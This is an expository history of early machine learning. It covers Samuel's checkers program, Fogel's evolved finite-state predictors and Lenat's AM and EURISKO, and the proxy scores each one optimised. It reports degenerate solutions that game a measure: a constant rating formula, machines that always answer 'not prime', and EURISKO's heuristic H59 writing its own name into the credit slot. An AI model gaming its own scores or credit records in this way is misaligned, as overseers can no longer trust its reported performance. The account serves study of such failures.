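Two ratings can agree even when both are wrong. Suppose the formula gives every position a score of 64. The quick rating and the value carried back from the look-ahead are then both 64. Delta is therefore zero on every move of every game, a perfect result by this measure, even though the formula contains no information about checkers.

Samuel himself points out in a footnote that his argument for the method contains a logical fallacy. The program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as a count of the squares on the board. He adds that forcing the program to include piece advantage prevents this.

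The fixed term makes the score change whenever one side gains a piece, so the formula cannot be constant even if its other terms are. Its sign also determines whether the program tries to gain pieces or lose them. Samuel notes that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the task.

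But the adjustable terms can still cancel the fixed one, a weakness that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss in their textbook on reinforcement learning. A toy version of the program gives piece advantage a fixed weight of 8 and has one adjustable term, the lead in pieces that are free to move. In the practice positions, a side's lead in movable pieces equals its lead in total pieces.

| Position | Lead in pieces | Lead in movable pieces | Score with adjustable weight +2 | Score with adjustable weight −8 |
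|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One piece ahead | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Two pieces ahead | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Three pieces behind | −3 | −3 | −30 | 0 |

With a weight of +2, the program gives a higher score to being ahead, but an unexpected capture produces a large delta. With a weight of −8, the score is always zero, so delta is always zero too. A learner that adjusted its weights only to make delta small would therefore select −8 over +2.

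The cancellation holds only while the two leads match. If the program is a piece ahead but that piece cannot move, the score becomes 8 and errors appear again. In a real game, several terms would have to offset piece advantage over a wide range of positions. Samuel described his list of terms as redundant, so some overlap of this kind is plausible.

Other parts of Samuel's design made it less likely that the formula would collapse to a constant. The strongest adjustable term always received the maximum weight, so the weights could not all shrink to zero. He also multiplied the effect of a correction by four when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss, which gave the real result some influence. Samuel identified the constant formula as a possible failure and guarded against it, but his 1959 paper contains no case in which the program arrived at one.

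Samuel's paper does record a smaller failure of the same type, in another version of the program that learned by storing positions with their scores. Two kings against one is a win from almost any arrangement of the pieces, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every available move led to a position marked as a win. The ratings were correct, but they did not distinguish a move that would finish the game from one that wasted time. Samuel writes that several early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly given the program a sense of direction. He solved this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move it had to travel back, so that a quick win rated higher than a slow one.

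### What went wrong in self-play

Samuel first tried to have one program learn while playing both sides, which he describes as relatively unsuccessful. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta used the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero.

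Samuel explained this drastic step as a way to move Alpha off a minor peak. It would also help against a formula whose scores were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning. Such a formula produces small deltas, so the learning rule does not correct it, and only lost games can reveal the problem. Samuel could also return the program to an earlier state by hand if the learning was clearly not working properly.

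The results of the first series of 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign, so that the program now counted against itself a feature it had previously counted in its favour, or the reverse. Samuel identified several causes:

- Bad play by the opponent often distorted the learning. If the opponent blundered, Alpha's position improved, delta was positive, and the terms that had rated the earlier position highly gained credit for the blunder. Samuel made the corrections for a positive delta milder and more selective.
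- New terms tended to become dominant on too little evidence. After a single move, a new term's correlation is as strong as it can be. He had already made the program treat new terms as if they had a record of 16 uses with no correlation, and now he also introduced them less often.
- Credit went to positions that allowed a spectacular move, when it belonged to earlier positions that had prepared the way. He let the program wait until delta was large enough to matter and then correct the rating from the start of that stretch. He admitted that this could push the credit too far back instead.

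The first of these is a clear case of a score improving without better play. Delta is meant to show that a rating was too low, but a strong position and a weak opponent can produce the same delta.

Samuel also worried that Alpha might win by luck, or might gain an early advantage and hold on to win even as its formula got worse. Beta would then adopt a bad formula because Alpha had won. He therefore required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta could adopt its formula. He presents the problem as a danger to avoid and does not report a particular game in which it happened.

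Even the record of wins was hard to interpret. In the last seven games of the first series, Alpha won two and lost five, its worst result of the series, yet by then the program was approaching the standard of play that earned it the description "a better-than-average player". Beta's improvement may explain this, since it kept receiving Alpha's formulas. Alpha's record improved from 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series to 18 wins, four losses and six draws in the second. Samuel thought this showed more stable learning, but he warned that the figures were not strictly comparable. Beta adopted new formulas less often by design, and for part of the tests a programming error stopped it from adopting any. The error probably made Alpha look better than it was, because an opponent that does not improve is easier to beat.

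To check the program without relying on Beta, Samuel used published games between strong players. At each turn he counted the legal moves that the program rated below the move in the book (L) and those it rated above it (H), then calculated (L − H)/(L + H) over the game. A program that always agreed with the book would score 1. A formula that rated every move the same would have perfect deltas but get no score on this test, because L and H would both be zero.

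### How well did it play?

Samuel's own claims were moderate. The version that stored positions had collected more than 53,000 of them, and he rated it a better-than-average novice but definitely not an expert. The version that adjusted its weights had weak openings but soon played a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. The paper's most striking claim is that a computer can learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program, which does not mean that it can play better than an expert. In 1961 Minsky called Samuel's program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

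Its reputation grew well beyond this. The University of Texas' *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a page of course notes, says that the 1959 program played at championship level. It also says the weights were rewarded or punished according to whether the program won or lost, which leaves out the comparison of ratings that made Samuel's method new. The program did win a game against a player named Robert Nealey, and people made much of it. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* blames Samuel's work for a false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, after which researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years.

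A single win against one opponent is weak evidence of mastery, for much the same reason that Alpha's wins against Beta were. Samuel later reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had greatly improved but still could not outplay checkers masters. By then he had replaced the weighted sum with a system of tables and was training the program mainly on published games.

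Samuel was harsher in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). The tables had shown real promise at first, but then even players below master level found the program's basic limitations and led it into lines of play where it did very badly. He wrote that when learning its weights, the program had to credit or debit all of the features more or less indiscriminately in any specific instance and rely on the average to come out right. He considered the resulting improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had any essential merit.

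## Why did Fogel's evolved machines answer "not prime" every time?

Samuel saw that his checkers program might settle on a formula that gives every position the same score, but he reported no case of this. A few years later, an experiment in artificial evolution did produce machines that always gave the same answer. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, who worked at the aircraft maker General Dynamics in San Diego, described it in their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*.

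Fogel thought that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a response that suits a goal. He reduced the environment to a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and set out to evolve machines that could predict the next symbol.

### Machines that predict the next symbol

Fogel's candidates were finite-state machines, whose only memory is their current state. When such a machine reads a symbol, that symbol and the current state determine which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next.

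For example, two states are enough to predict the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1. When the machine reads a 0 in state A, it predicts 0 and moves to state B. When it reads a 0 in state B, it predicts 1 and returns to A. When it reads a 1 in state A, it predicts 0 and stays there. Being in state B means the machine has just read the first of the two 0s.

Scoring compares each output with the next input. Eiben and Smith (2011), in *Evolutionary Programming*, give the example of a machine that reads 011101 and outputs 110111. Its first, second and fifth predictions are right, and its third and fourth are wrong. The sixth can't be scored because the next symbol has not arrived yet, so the machine scores three out of five.

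Fogel's son David lists the steps of the method in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (David Fogel, 1994). The computer runs each machine over all the symbols seen so far and calculates its average payoff per prediction. It then copies each machine with a random mutation, scores the copies in the same way, and keeps the best of the originals and copies. After some rounds, the best machine predicts the next symbol, which none of the machines has seen. The computer then adds the true symbol to the history and repeats the process.

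A mutation can change an output symbol, redirect a move between states, add or delete a state, or change the starting state. The method can also run with a single parent. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) outlines a version in which one machine produces one offspring and the higher scorer of the two becomes the next parent.

The experimenter chooses the payoff. It can give one point for a correct symbol and nothing for a wrong one, or penalize large errors more than small ones.

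### The penalty on size

The first experiments used a repeating pattern of 12 symbols, 101110011101. *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a set of course slides summarising the book of the same title, describes the set-up. The computer started with copies of one five-state machine, gave each of three parents one mutated offspring, and kept the best three of the six. In one of the four experiments, perfect predictors appeared after the 19th symbol. The final machines had between eight and ten states.

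These runs put no limit on the machines' size, so a machine with enough states could store the history, one state per symbol, and score perfectly on everything it had seen without finding any pattern that would help predict the next symbol. Fogel's group therefore repeated one experiment with a penalty of 0.01 per state, so an extra state had to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point to be worth keeping. The machines became much smaller, and their predictions differed noticeably only near the beginning.

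### The prime-number run

The group then replaced the repeating pattern with one that never repeats. Each whole number's symbol was 1 if the number was prime and 0 if not, so the numbers from 1 to 11 gave 01101010001. The computer kept five machines, ran ten rounds of mutation and selection before each new prediction, and again subtracted 0.01 per state.

According to the course slides, the machines ended up predicting quite well with very few states. They did this by answering "not prime" every time, which requires only one state and works, according to the slides, because primes become less frequent as the numbers get larger.

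A machine that always answers "not prime" scores higher as the sequence of numbers gets longer, because primes become rarer. There are 25 primes among the first 100 numbers, so the machine is right 75% of the time. With 168 primes among the first 1,000 numbers, its accuracy is 83.2%, and with 78,498 among the first million, it is 92.2%.

A machine with six states could do better. Every prime above 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of six, so the machine can count in cycles of six and answer "prime" only at those two positions. This rules out exactly the numbers divisible by 2 or 3. The table compares the two machines, assuming that the score covers every number so far.

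| Numbers so far | Always "not prime" (1 state) | After the penalty | Counting in sixes (6 states) | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% | 74.0 | 88.0% | 82.0 |
| 200 | 77.0% | 76.0 | 87.5% | 81.5 |
| 400 | 80.5% | 79.5 | 85.3% | 79.3 |
| 1,000 | 83.2% | 82.2 | 83.1% | 77.1 |

For sequences of up to nearly 400 numbers, a machine that counts in sixes and answers "prime" for every number not divisible by 2 or 3 scores higher than one that always answers "not prime", even after the penalty. By 1,000 numbers, it scores slightly lower even without the penalty. Only 166 of the 333 numbers not divisible by 2 or 3 are prime, so its "prime" answers are wrong just over half the time.

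A machine that also ruled out multiples of 5 would be right for 896 of the first 1,000 numbers, compared with 832 for one that always answered "not prime". But if it simply counted, it would need 30 states, and the penalty would take 30 percentage points off its score. The penalty that stopped machines from memorising the sequence would therefore also make this better predictor score lower overall.

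The constant answer may also have taken over early, when counting in sixes would still have scored better, because the steps in between score badly. A machine that answers "not prime" for even numbers and "prime" for odd ones is right for 73 of the first 100 numbers, two fewer than the constant answer, and it needs a second state. A search that adds one state at a time and keeps the highest scorers would tend to discard this machine before it could develop into the six-state counter. Evolution does not have to take this exact route, so the calculation shows only that the constant answer could keep a better one from evolving.

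### Changing the payoff

Raising the reward for a correct "prime" doesn't help a learner that can give only constant answers. Once the reward is high enough, the learner switches from always answering "not prime" to always answering "prime", which is also useless. Suppose a correct "prime" earns *r* points and a correct "not prime" still earns one. Over the first 1,000 numbers, always answering "not prime" earns 832 points and always answering "prime" earns 168*r*, so the second scores higher once *r* exceeds 832/168, or about 4.95.

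A learner that can do more has other options, as the totals for 1,000 numbers show. They leave out the penalty on states.

| Points for a correct "prime" | Always "not prime" | Always "prime" | "Prime" for every odd number | "Prime" unless divisible by 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832 | 168 | 666 | 831 |
| 4 | 832 | 672 | 1,167 | 1,329 |
| 5 | 832 | 840 | 1,334 | 1,495 |
| 10 | 832 | 1,680 | 2,169 | 2,325 |

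With equal payoffs, learning about even numbers lowers a machine's score by 166 points. When a prime is worth four points, the same step raises the score by 335, and learning about multiples of 3 adds another 162. Each step towards the better machine now raises the score. This matters more than the switch at 4.95, as long as the search can reach a second state and the penalty for adding it does not outweigh the gain.

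Fogel's group gave a bonus for rare events instead of using a fixed *r*. According to the course slides, a correct 1 scored the number of 0s before it, and a correct 0 scored the number of 1s before it.

This description allows two readings, and a different constant answer scores higher under each. If the count starts at the beginning of the sequence, then across 1,000 numbers always answering "not prime" scores 77,845 points and always answering "prime" scores 61,931. If the count covers only the unbroken run of symbols just before the number, "not prime" scores 168 and "prime" scores 829. Ruling out multiples of 2 and 3 beats both constant answers on either reading, with more than 111,000 points on the first and 996 on the second.

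The machines quickly learned to treat numbers divisible by 2 and 3 as not prime, and showed some hints of starting to do the same with multiples of 5. The change of payoff probably explains much of this, but the group had also increased the *recall length*, the number of symbols a machine reads before it has to predict. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

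### Exploitation or a good prediction?

Always answering "not prime" is clearly a degenerate solution. Whether it is also an exploit depends on what Fogel's group wanted.

If the aim was the highest share of correct predictions from a small machine, answering "not prime" every time was reasonable. A machine with one or two states cannot keep track of divisibility by several numbers at once. It is like a desert weather forecaster with no instruments or records, who is usually right to predict no rain and could hardly do better. Fogel's definition of intelligence also refers to a goal, and the payoff was the machines' only goal.

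But if the task was to tell primes from other numbers, the constant answer fails, since it finds none of the 168 primes. The group seem to have cared about this at least somewhat, because they rewrote the payoff so that this answer would no longer be enough, when they could have stopped at a small machine with a good score. Barricelli had similarly changed his copying rule to slow down the parasites. Fogel's case is milder, since nothing in the run harmed anything else and anyone who looked at the outputs could see what had happened.

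A score of 83% would not have revealed that the machines always answered "not prime", because a predictor that ignores its input and always gives that answer gets the same score. Minsky had argued in 1961 that Friedberg's learning machine should do better than chance before anyone credited its learning rule. For a sequence in which one symbol is much more common than the other, the equivalent test is whether a predictor does better than always naming the common symbol.

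### Large claims for small machines

The book drew much larger conclusions from its experiments. *Evolutionary Programming*, a second version of the slides, summarises its argument that science can be seen as an evolutionary process that generates and tests models, so simulated evolution amounts to mechanising the scientific method. The book also concluded that induction, once thought to require creativity and imagination, had become a routine procedure, and that machines with the goal of preserving themselves might even begin to display self-awareness.

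The first prime run is weak evidence for the claim about induction, because the procedure generated and tested models, then chose one that contained no information about which numbers are prime. The second run is better evidence, because the machines found two real regularities that nobody had programmed into them. But people still had to notice that the first payoff was inadequate and design another, which was not part of the mechanised procedure.

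Another experiment compared the evolutionary process with people, who saw ten symbols at a time and had to predict the next. The process consistently did better. One objection is that the comparison was unfair because the machines went through many rounds of change while the people stayed the same. The reply in the slides is that the intelligence belongs to the whole process, not to any one machine, and that the aim was a process that keeps producing the best machine for its current surroundings. David Fogel similarly describes prediction as a series of optimisation problems in which the fitness function changes as new symbols arrive.

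This is a fair answer to someone who judges the method by a single machine, but it does not solve the problem of the constant "not prime" answer. Primes become rarer as the numbers grow, so a process that keeps adapting to accuracy alone gains less and less by giving up that answer.

The group had a related difficulty in its work on recognising signals. They prepared 16 signals in four sets of four, with roughly the same peaks and valleys within each set. They evolved a predictor for each signal and tested it on the others, expecting it to do best on signals from its own set. Each predictor did very well on its own signal, but the scores on the other signals did not match the four sets.

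Fogel responded that nobody had required the machines to judge similarity as a person would, and he blamed such a requirement for holding back artificial intelligence. He was right about the payoff, which depended only on how far each prediction was from the true symbol. But the group had built the four sets around similarities that a person would see and had hoped the scores would match them.

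## How did AM and EURISKO decide what was worth pursuing?

Fogel's group could rewrite their payoff because they knew which numbers were prime and could see the machines missing them. Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, wanted a program that would do mathematical research. Nobody has a list of right answers in advance for such research, so the program would have to rate its own ideas.

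*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes Lenat's disappointment with an earlier program, Beings, in which about a hundred pieces of code, each standing for an expert, worked together to write other programs. Beings reproduced a well-known program from another researcher's thesis but could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each expert only the facts needed for that job. He concluded that a very specific target had made the work too easy. He chose mathematics next because a researcher there can play with concepts without a particular goal.

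Lenat (1976) explains in his doctoral thesis, *AM*, that the program of that name had no theorems it was supposed to find and could never succeed or fail in any absolute sense. It aimed only to maximise the interestingness of its own activities. Interestingness was therefore a proxy for mathematical value, and AM calculated it from rules Lenat had written.

### Concepts, tasks and reasons

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, including Definitions, Examples, Generalizations and Worth. It started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and most of their slots were blank. Lenat gave it no numbers and no notion of proof. AM only filled in slots and checked them, and new concepts arose along the way.

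AM could have some 4,000 blank slots at any moment, and each task took 10 or 20 seconds, so it could carry out only a small share of the possible tasks. Lenat estimated that typically about six of the possible tasks would look reasonable to a person watching. AM kept a list of tasks called the *agenda*, ordered by priority, and repeatedly carried out the one at the top. Only heuristics could add tasks to the agenda, and each task had to come with a reason.

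Each of AM's roughly 250 heuristics had a condition and a list of actions, which could fill in a slot, create a concept or propose a task. One heuristic proposed generalising any test that very few examples passed. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two equal pairs, this heuristic proposed generalising list equality. It rated its reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which is 3 × 242/2, or 363. The same idea worked very well on sets, where AM loosened "is the same set as" to "has the same length as" and built the natural numbers on that.

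One formula turned the reasons into a priority:

priority = R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

AM calculated R by squaring the rating of each reason, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by 1,000, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the task is to check the examples of prime numbers. Checking has a worth of 100, the Examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the part in brackets comes to 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give an R of about 0.648, and multiplying the two gives a priority of 408. The priority also determined how much computing time the task got, in this case about 41 seconds.

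AM could not interpret the reasons and could only check whether two of them were exactly the same sentence. If a heuristic repeated the 500-point reason in different words, the priority in this example would rise from 408 to 516. Lenat knew about this weakness and remarked that people share it.

Lenat reports that the exact form of the formula made little difference. In another experiment, AM alternated between the top task and one chosen at random, and it ran only about half as fast. This is roughly what we would expect if the random tasks neither helped nor did harm, so the ratings do seem to have been useful. But he also reports that the random tasks destroyed AM's credibility with its user as a rational researcher, so choosing plausible tasks was partly a way of making AM look intelligent.

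### How AM arrived at prime numbers

Lenat's thesis follows one of AM's discoveries through three consecutive tasks, with some of the program's wording tidied up. AM had already defined natural numbers (task 44) and multiplication (task 57), and had just defined "divisors of a number".

In task 65, it looked for examples of this new concept and found 26, such as the divisors of 6, which are 1, 2, 3 and 6. One reason for the task was that the concept had no examples yet. Another was that multiplication, a related concept, had a high rating.

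Task 66 came from a heuristic for examining extreme cases, here numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers with zero divisors and only one, the number 1, with a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, which it made a new concept, and 11 with three. To look for a pattern among the 11, it took one of them, 49, and found that it belonged to two other concepts, odd numbers and perfect squares. AM tested both on the other ten, and only "perfect squares" held for all of them.

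In task 67, AM therefore took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two divisors, and the converse seemed to hold. AM did not prove this, but the reason is that if *p* is prime, the only divisors of *p*² are 1, *p* and *p*². AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised its ratings of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700, and "divisors of" from 300 to 400. The user then told AM to call the numbers with two divisors "primes".

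AM raised its rating of primes sixfold because it found an unexpected connection between two concepts it had defined separately. Surprise was a good proxy for importance here, since primes are important, and AM soon conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes. But the connection with squares is a minor fact about primes, and AM would have raised the ratings in the same way for an equally surprising connection between two useless concepts.

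### Why AM stalled

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) blames the heuristics, which he had written for set theory. AM attached each heuristic to the most general concept it applied to, and more specialised concepts inherited it. AM had no heuristics about pairs of primes that differ by two, so when it worked on them it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets before it reached a concept with a few heuristics attached.

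Some of the rules AM carried over from set theory worked badly in number theory. For example, generalising a test that few things pass is useful in set theory, but Lenat calls it worse than useless in number theory. The rule had helped AM reach the concept of numbers, and AM kept using it to propose and rate tasks in the same way after it had stopped being a good guide.

AM's ratings gave some sign of trouble at task 106, when the program printed a warning that no task on the agenda had an interestingness above 200. AM could respond only by carrying out the best task left, and it could not write better heuristics.

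Lenat tested his diagnosis by adding some heuristics for the new concepts. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts rose slightly, which is only modest support for the diagnosis. In 1983, Lenat described a second cause, which also explains why AM had done so well at first.

### Why heuristics became part of the search

After AM stalled, Lenat reasoned that new concepts need new heuristics, and that if heuristics can guide the discovery of concepts, perhaps they can also guide the discovery of other heuristics. He proposed a successor that would treat heuristics as another field to explore, alongside mathematics or electronics. A rule such as "if something has often been useful, try to generalise it" could then apply to other rules as well as to mathematical operations.

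Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976, and the first results were terrible. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* traces the problem to how AM had stored its ideas. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering this code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places defines a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept.

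Small changes like this often produced sensible mathematics because Lisp can express many mathematical ideas very briefly. Lenat admits that this description makes AM's success look much more like a fluke. As the run continued, definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes were less likely to produce anything useful. Heuristics were even harder to change usefully, since many had a condition or an action more than a page long. Minsky had seen a similar difficulty in Friedberg's search, where single changes to a program were rarely useful.

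Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of small slots. For example, many heuristics printed something near the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it. Over several years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three, and a high proportion of altered heuristics began to be useful.

### Three loops and a review

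EURISKO had records, called *units*, for mathematical concepts, weapons in a war game, heuristics, and even each type of slot. The same rules could apply to all of them.

The program ran in three nested loops:

- In the outer loop, it chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anything from minutes to, rarely, days of computing time.
- In the middle loop, it chose a task within that topic, such as finding examples of prime palindromes.
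- In the inner loop, it chose a heuristic relevant to the task and carried it out, which usually took about a minute.

EURISKO had a separate agenda for each topic, whereas AM had a single agenda. Lenat wanted to keep the program from leaving a field as soon as results stopped. He thought research fields often seem to stagnate before another burst of discoveries, so a program that always moved on at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

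Before EURISKO started the task at the top of its agenda, it recalculated the task's priority, because the reasons for doing the task might be out of date. If the priority had fallen below that of the next task, EURISKO moved the task down to its new place and looked at the top of the agenda again.

EURISKO ended each pass through a loop with a review, which Lenat called a post-mortem. After a task, it recorded how many heuristics had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used, and it reconsidered whether the task was worth another attempt. If the task had failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible. The review of a single heuristic was simpler, recording the time and space used, the units created and similar facts. Other heuristics could learn from these records.

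### Worth, MyWorth and MyCreator

In a program like EURISKO, "ships are large" could mean that each ship is big or that the record describing ships takes up a lot of memory. EURISKO separated these meanings by putting "My" at the start of any slot that described a unit as a piece of data. In the unit called EnergyGun, Creator would name the inventor of the gun, while MyCreator named whoever or whatever had made the unit.

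EURISKO gave each unit two ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1000. *Worth* measured how useful the thing a unit represented was in its own domain. *MyWorth* measured how useful the unit itself had been to EURISKO, taking into account how compact it was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had used it, and how often changes to it had been useful.

Lenat created the EnergyGun unit on 4 June 1981 by editing a copy of the nuclear missile unit. It was one of 146 units that described the war game Traveller, whose 1981 and 1982 fleet tournaments EURISKO later won. EnergyGun's two ratings both started at 500 and fell for different reasons.

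| Slot | At first | Later | What it rated | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 500 | 100 | The usefulness of energy guns on ships | Heavy armour made ships immune to them, so ships that relied on them lost simulated battles |
| MyWorth | 500 | 400 | The usefulness of the EnergyGun unit to EURISKO | The program spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little |

The two ratings could also have moved in opposite directions. A useless weapon that suggested a valuable analogy, for example, would have lost Worth and gained MyWorth.

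The fall in Worth also shows how hard credit assignment remained. The battles correctly lowered the energy gun's rating but did not identify the reason. EURISKO used the lower rating to form a new heuristic, that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, but they were losing mainly because of the armour. Lenat says the program reached a correct heuristic by mistake, though he still considered it a good one.

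Heuristics had a Worth too, and EURISKO preferred a heuristic with higher Worth if other considerations were equal. Very general methods, such as hill-climbing, had a fairly low Worth because few of them had ever produced a useful result.

The Worth of a heuristic was harder to check than the Worth of a weapon. A simulated battle had a winner regardless of how highly EURISKO rated the ships. A heuristic in mathematics produced concepts and conjectures, which the program also had to rate. If it overrated a conjecture, it could also overrate the heuristic that produced it.

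To credit the right heuristic, EURISKO recorded each unit's creator in a slot called MyCreator. The slot held the name of the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had synthesised it. At the start of the Traveller work, Johnson writes, every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name, and as the program ran, more and more contained the names of heuristics. Other heuristics could then look for patterns, for example in everything that a certain new heuristic had tried to make.

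But MyCreator was an ordinary slot that heuristics could rewrite, and one called H59 later wrote its own name there.

### What EURISKO could change

EURISKO changed its heuristics with the same methods it used to change its other concepts. For example, a heuristic called H12 had been useful many times, so another heuristic proposed a more general version. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task, and a more careful test for whether it actually was. The quick test joined several conditions with "and", which EURISKO replaced with "or" so that any one of them was enough.

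The new version passed the quick test for potential relevance much more often than H12, but it passed the careful test no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in any condition of a heuristic, and another prohibited generalising the quick test. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded its performance. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

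EURISKO could also create new types of slot. When it worked on the design of computer chips, the Parts slot of some devices filled up with dozens or hundreds of entries. The long lists triggered a heuristic for splitting the slot, and EURISKO replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on. On average, it added one type of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Changing its own Lisp code was riskier for EURISKO. Lisp's EQ function tests whether two expressions are the same object in memory, while EQUAL tests whether their contents match. EQ is faster but sometimes gives the wrong answer. EURISKO had a heuristic for replacing one function with another *wherever possible* if the second could *often* replace the first and used fewer resources. It therefore replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, though a few changes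 of this kind improved the program.

Lenat also stored the control procedure, the loops that ran EURISKO, as units so that the program could make meaningful changes to its own control code, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". He thought EURISKO did not know enough about programming or about how learning works. These units still helped EURISKO explain what it was doing, find rules that ran too slowly and notice when it might be in an infinite loop.

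### Results in mathematics

Lenat first tried EURISKO on the set theory that AM had started from. He gave it 50 heuristics, which were more general than AM's 243 and covered most of what those had done, and it rediscovered many of AM's results. EURISKO spent about half of its time on useful concepts, a quarter on awful ones, and the rest on attempts to create heuristics and types of slot.

Starting with about 200 mathematical concepts, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered 1,000 more. It judged 200 of these interesting, and Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed this. The 200 included seven useful new types of slot and 11 valuable new heuristics, or about one such heuristic for every 45 hours of computing.

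Human inspection can catch a worthless concept that the program rated highly. It does not show how many good concepts were among the 800 that EURISKO passed over, unless someone inspected those too. Lenat also "hand-smoothed" many of the program's number theory concepts, for example by replacing a slow method of factoring numbers with a fast one.

One of the new heuristics was about inverse functions, which undo other functions. Under this heuristic, the program should look for a fast way to compute an inverse if it is going to use that inverse even once. EURISKO had found that multiplying numbers is quick but listing all the ways to factor a number is slow. This is sensible advice about saving computing time, but EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. AM had stalled because it lacked such rules.

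Lenat suggested two explanations. Either mathematicians had explored these subjects so thoroughly that simple generalisation and analogy could find little more, or he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He concluded that a discovery program should work in fields that people had barely explored and where it could test ideas by simulation.

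## How did EURISKO win the Traveller fleet tournaments?

Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game from Game Designers' Workshop, met both of Lenat's conditions. In one of its supplements, *Trillion Credit Squadron*, players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. Players had tried only a few of the possible fleets, and a computer could simulate a battle between any two. The publisher ran a national tournament for the supplement on the July 4 weekends of 1981 and 1982. Lenat reports that nobody connected with EURISKO had played the game, or seen anyone play it, before the 1981 tournament.

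### A contest of designs

Each player brought a finished fleet that cost no more than a trillion imaginary credits. The tournament had six single-elimination rounds, and the winner's fleet was fully restored after each battle. In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete asked other Traveller players online about the event, and one quoted the limits for 1981. A fleet could have at most 200 pilots, every ship had to accelerate at 1 g or more, and the squadron had to be capable of "jump-3", a class of interstellar jump that uses a lot of fuel.

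More than a hundred pages of rules covered costs and trade-offs. Thicker armour, for example, makes a ship heavier and therefore less agile, unless the designer pays for bigger engines and more fuel. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, giving about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ones. The game's designers had modelled all this with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of things whose costs and benefits simply add up. They concluded from the model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most entrants designed similar fleets.

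Players had little to decide once a battle began. In *HG Starships*, Munn, Clark and other players discuss the tournament, and one complains that a commander mainly chooses which ships fight in front, which wait in reserve, and what to shoot at. Lenat also calls most of the battles tactically trivial. This suited EURISKO, which could do its work in advance and leave the playing to a person.

### Learning from simulated battles

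The 146 units that Lenat typed in for Traveller included weapons, types of damage and parts of ships, as well as general concepts such as a game. One unit represented playing a fleet battle. It had no examples, so a general heuristic added a task to the Games agenda to find some. Each example required simulating a battle between two fleets, so the evolution of fleets began as a routine attempt to fill in missing examples.

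Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun. EURISKO made random changes to the number of ships, their size or their weapons, threw out designs that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes of computing. If one side's advantage kept growing, EURISKO ended the battle early and counted it as a win for that side. It counted a battle as a draw if the balance hardly changed for several rounds.

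After a battle, EURISKO tried to find out why the winner had won:

1. It listed the differences between the two fleets.
2. It wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have been enough to prefer the winning design.
3. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and violated the others, and simulated battles between them.

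Suppose the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour than the loser. "More ships are better" and "more armour is better" would both explain the result. A battle between many thinly armoured ships and a few thickly armoured ones would help to distinguish between these explanations. Running such tests handles credit assignment much better than Friedberg's machine did, because that machine never tested which instructions mattered.

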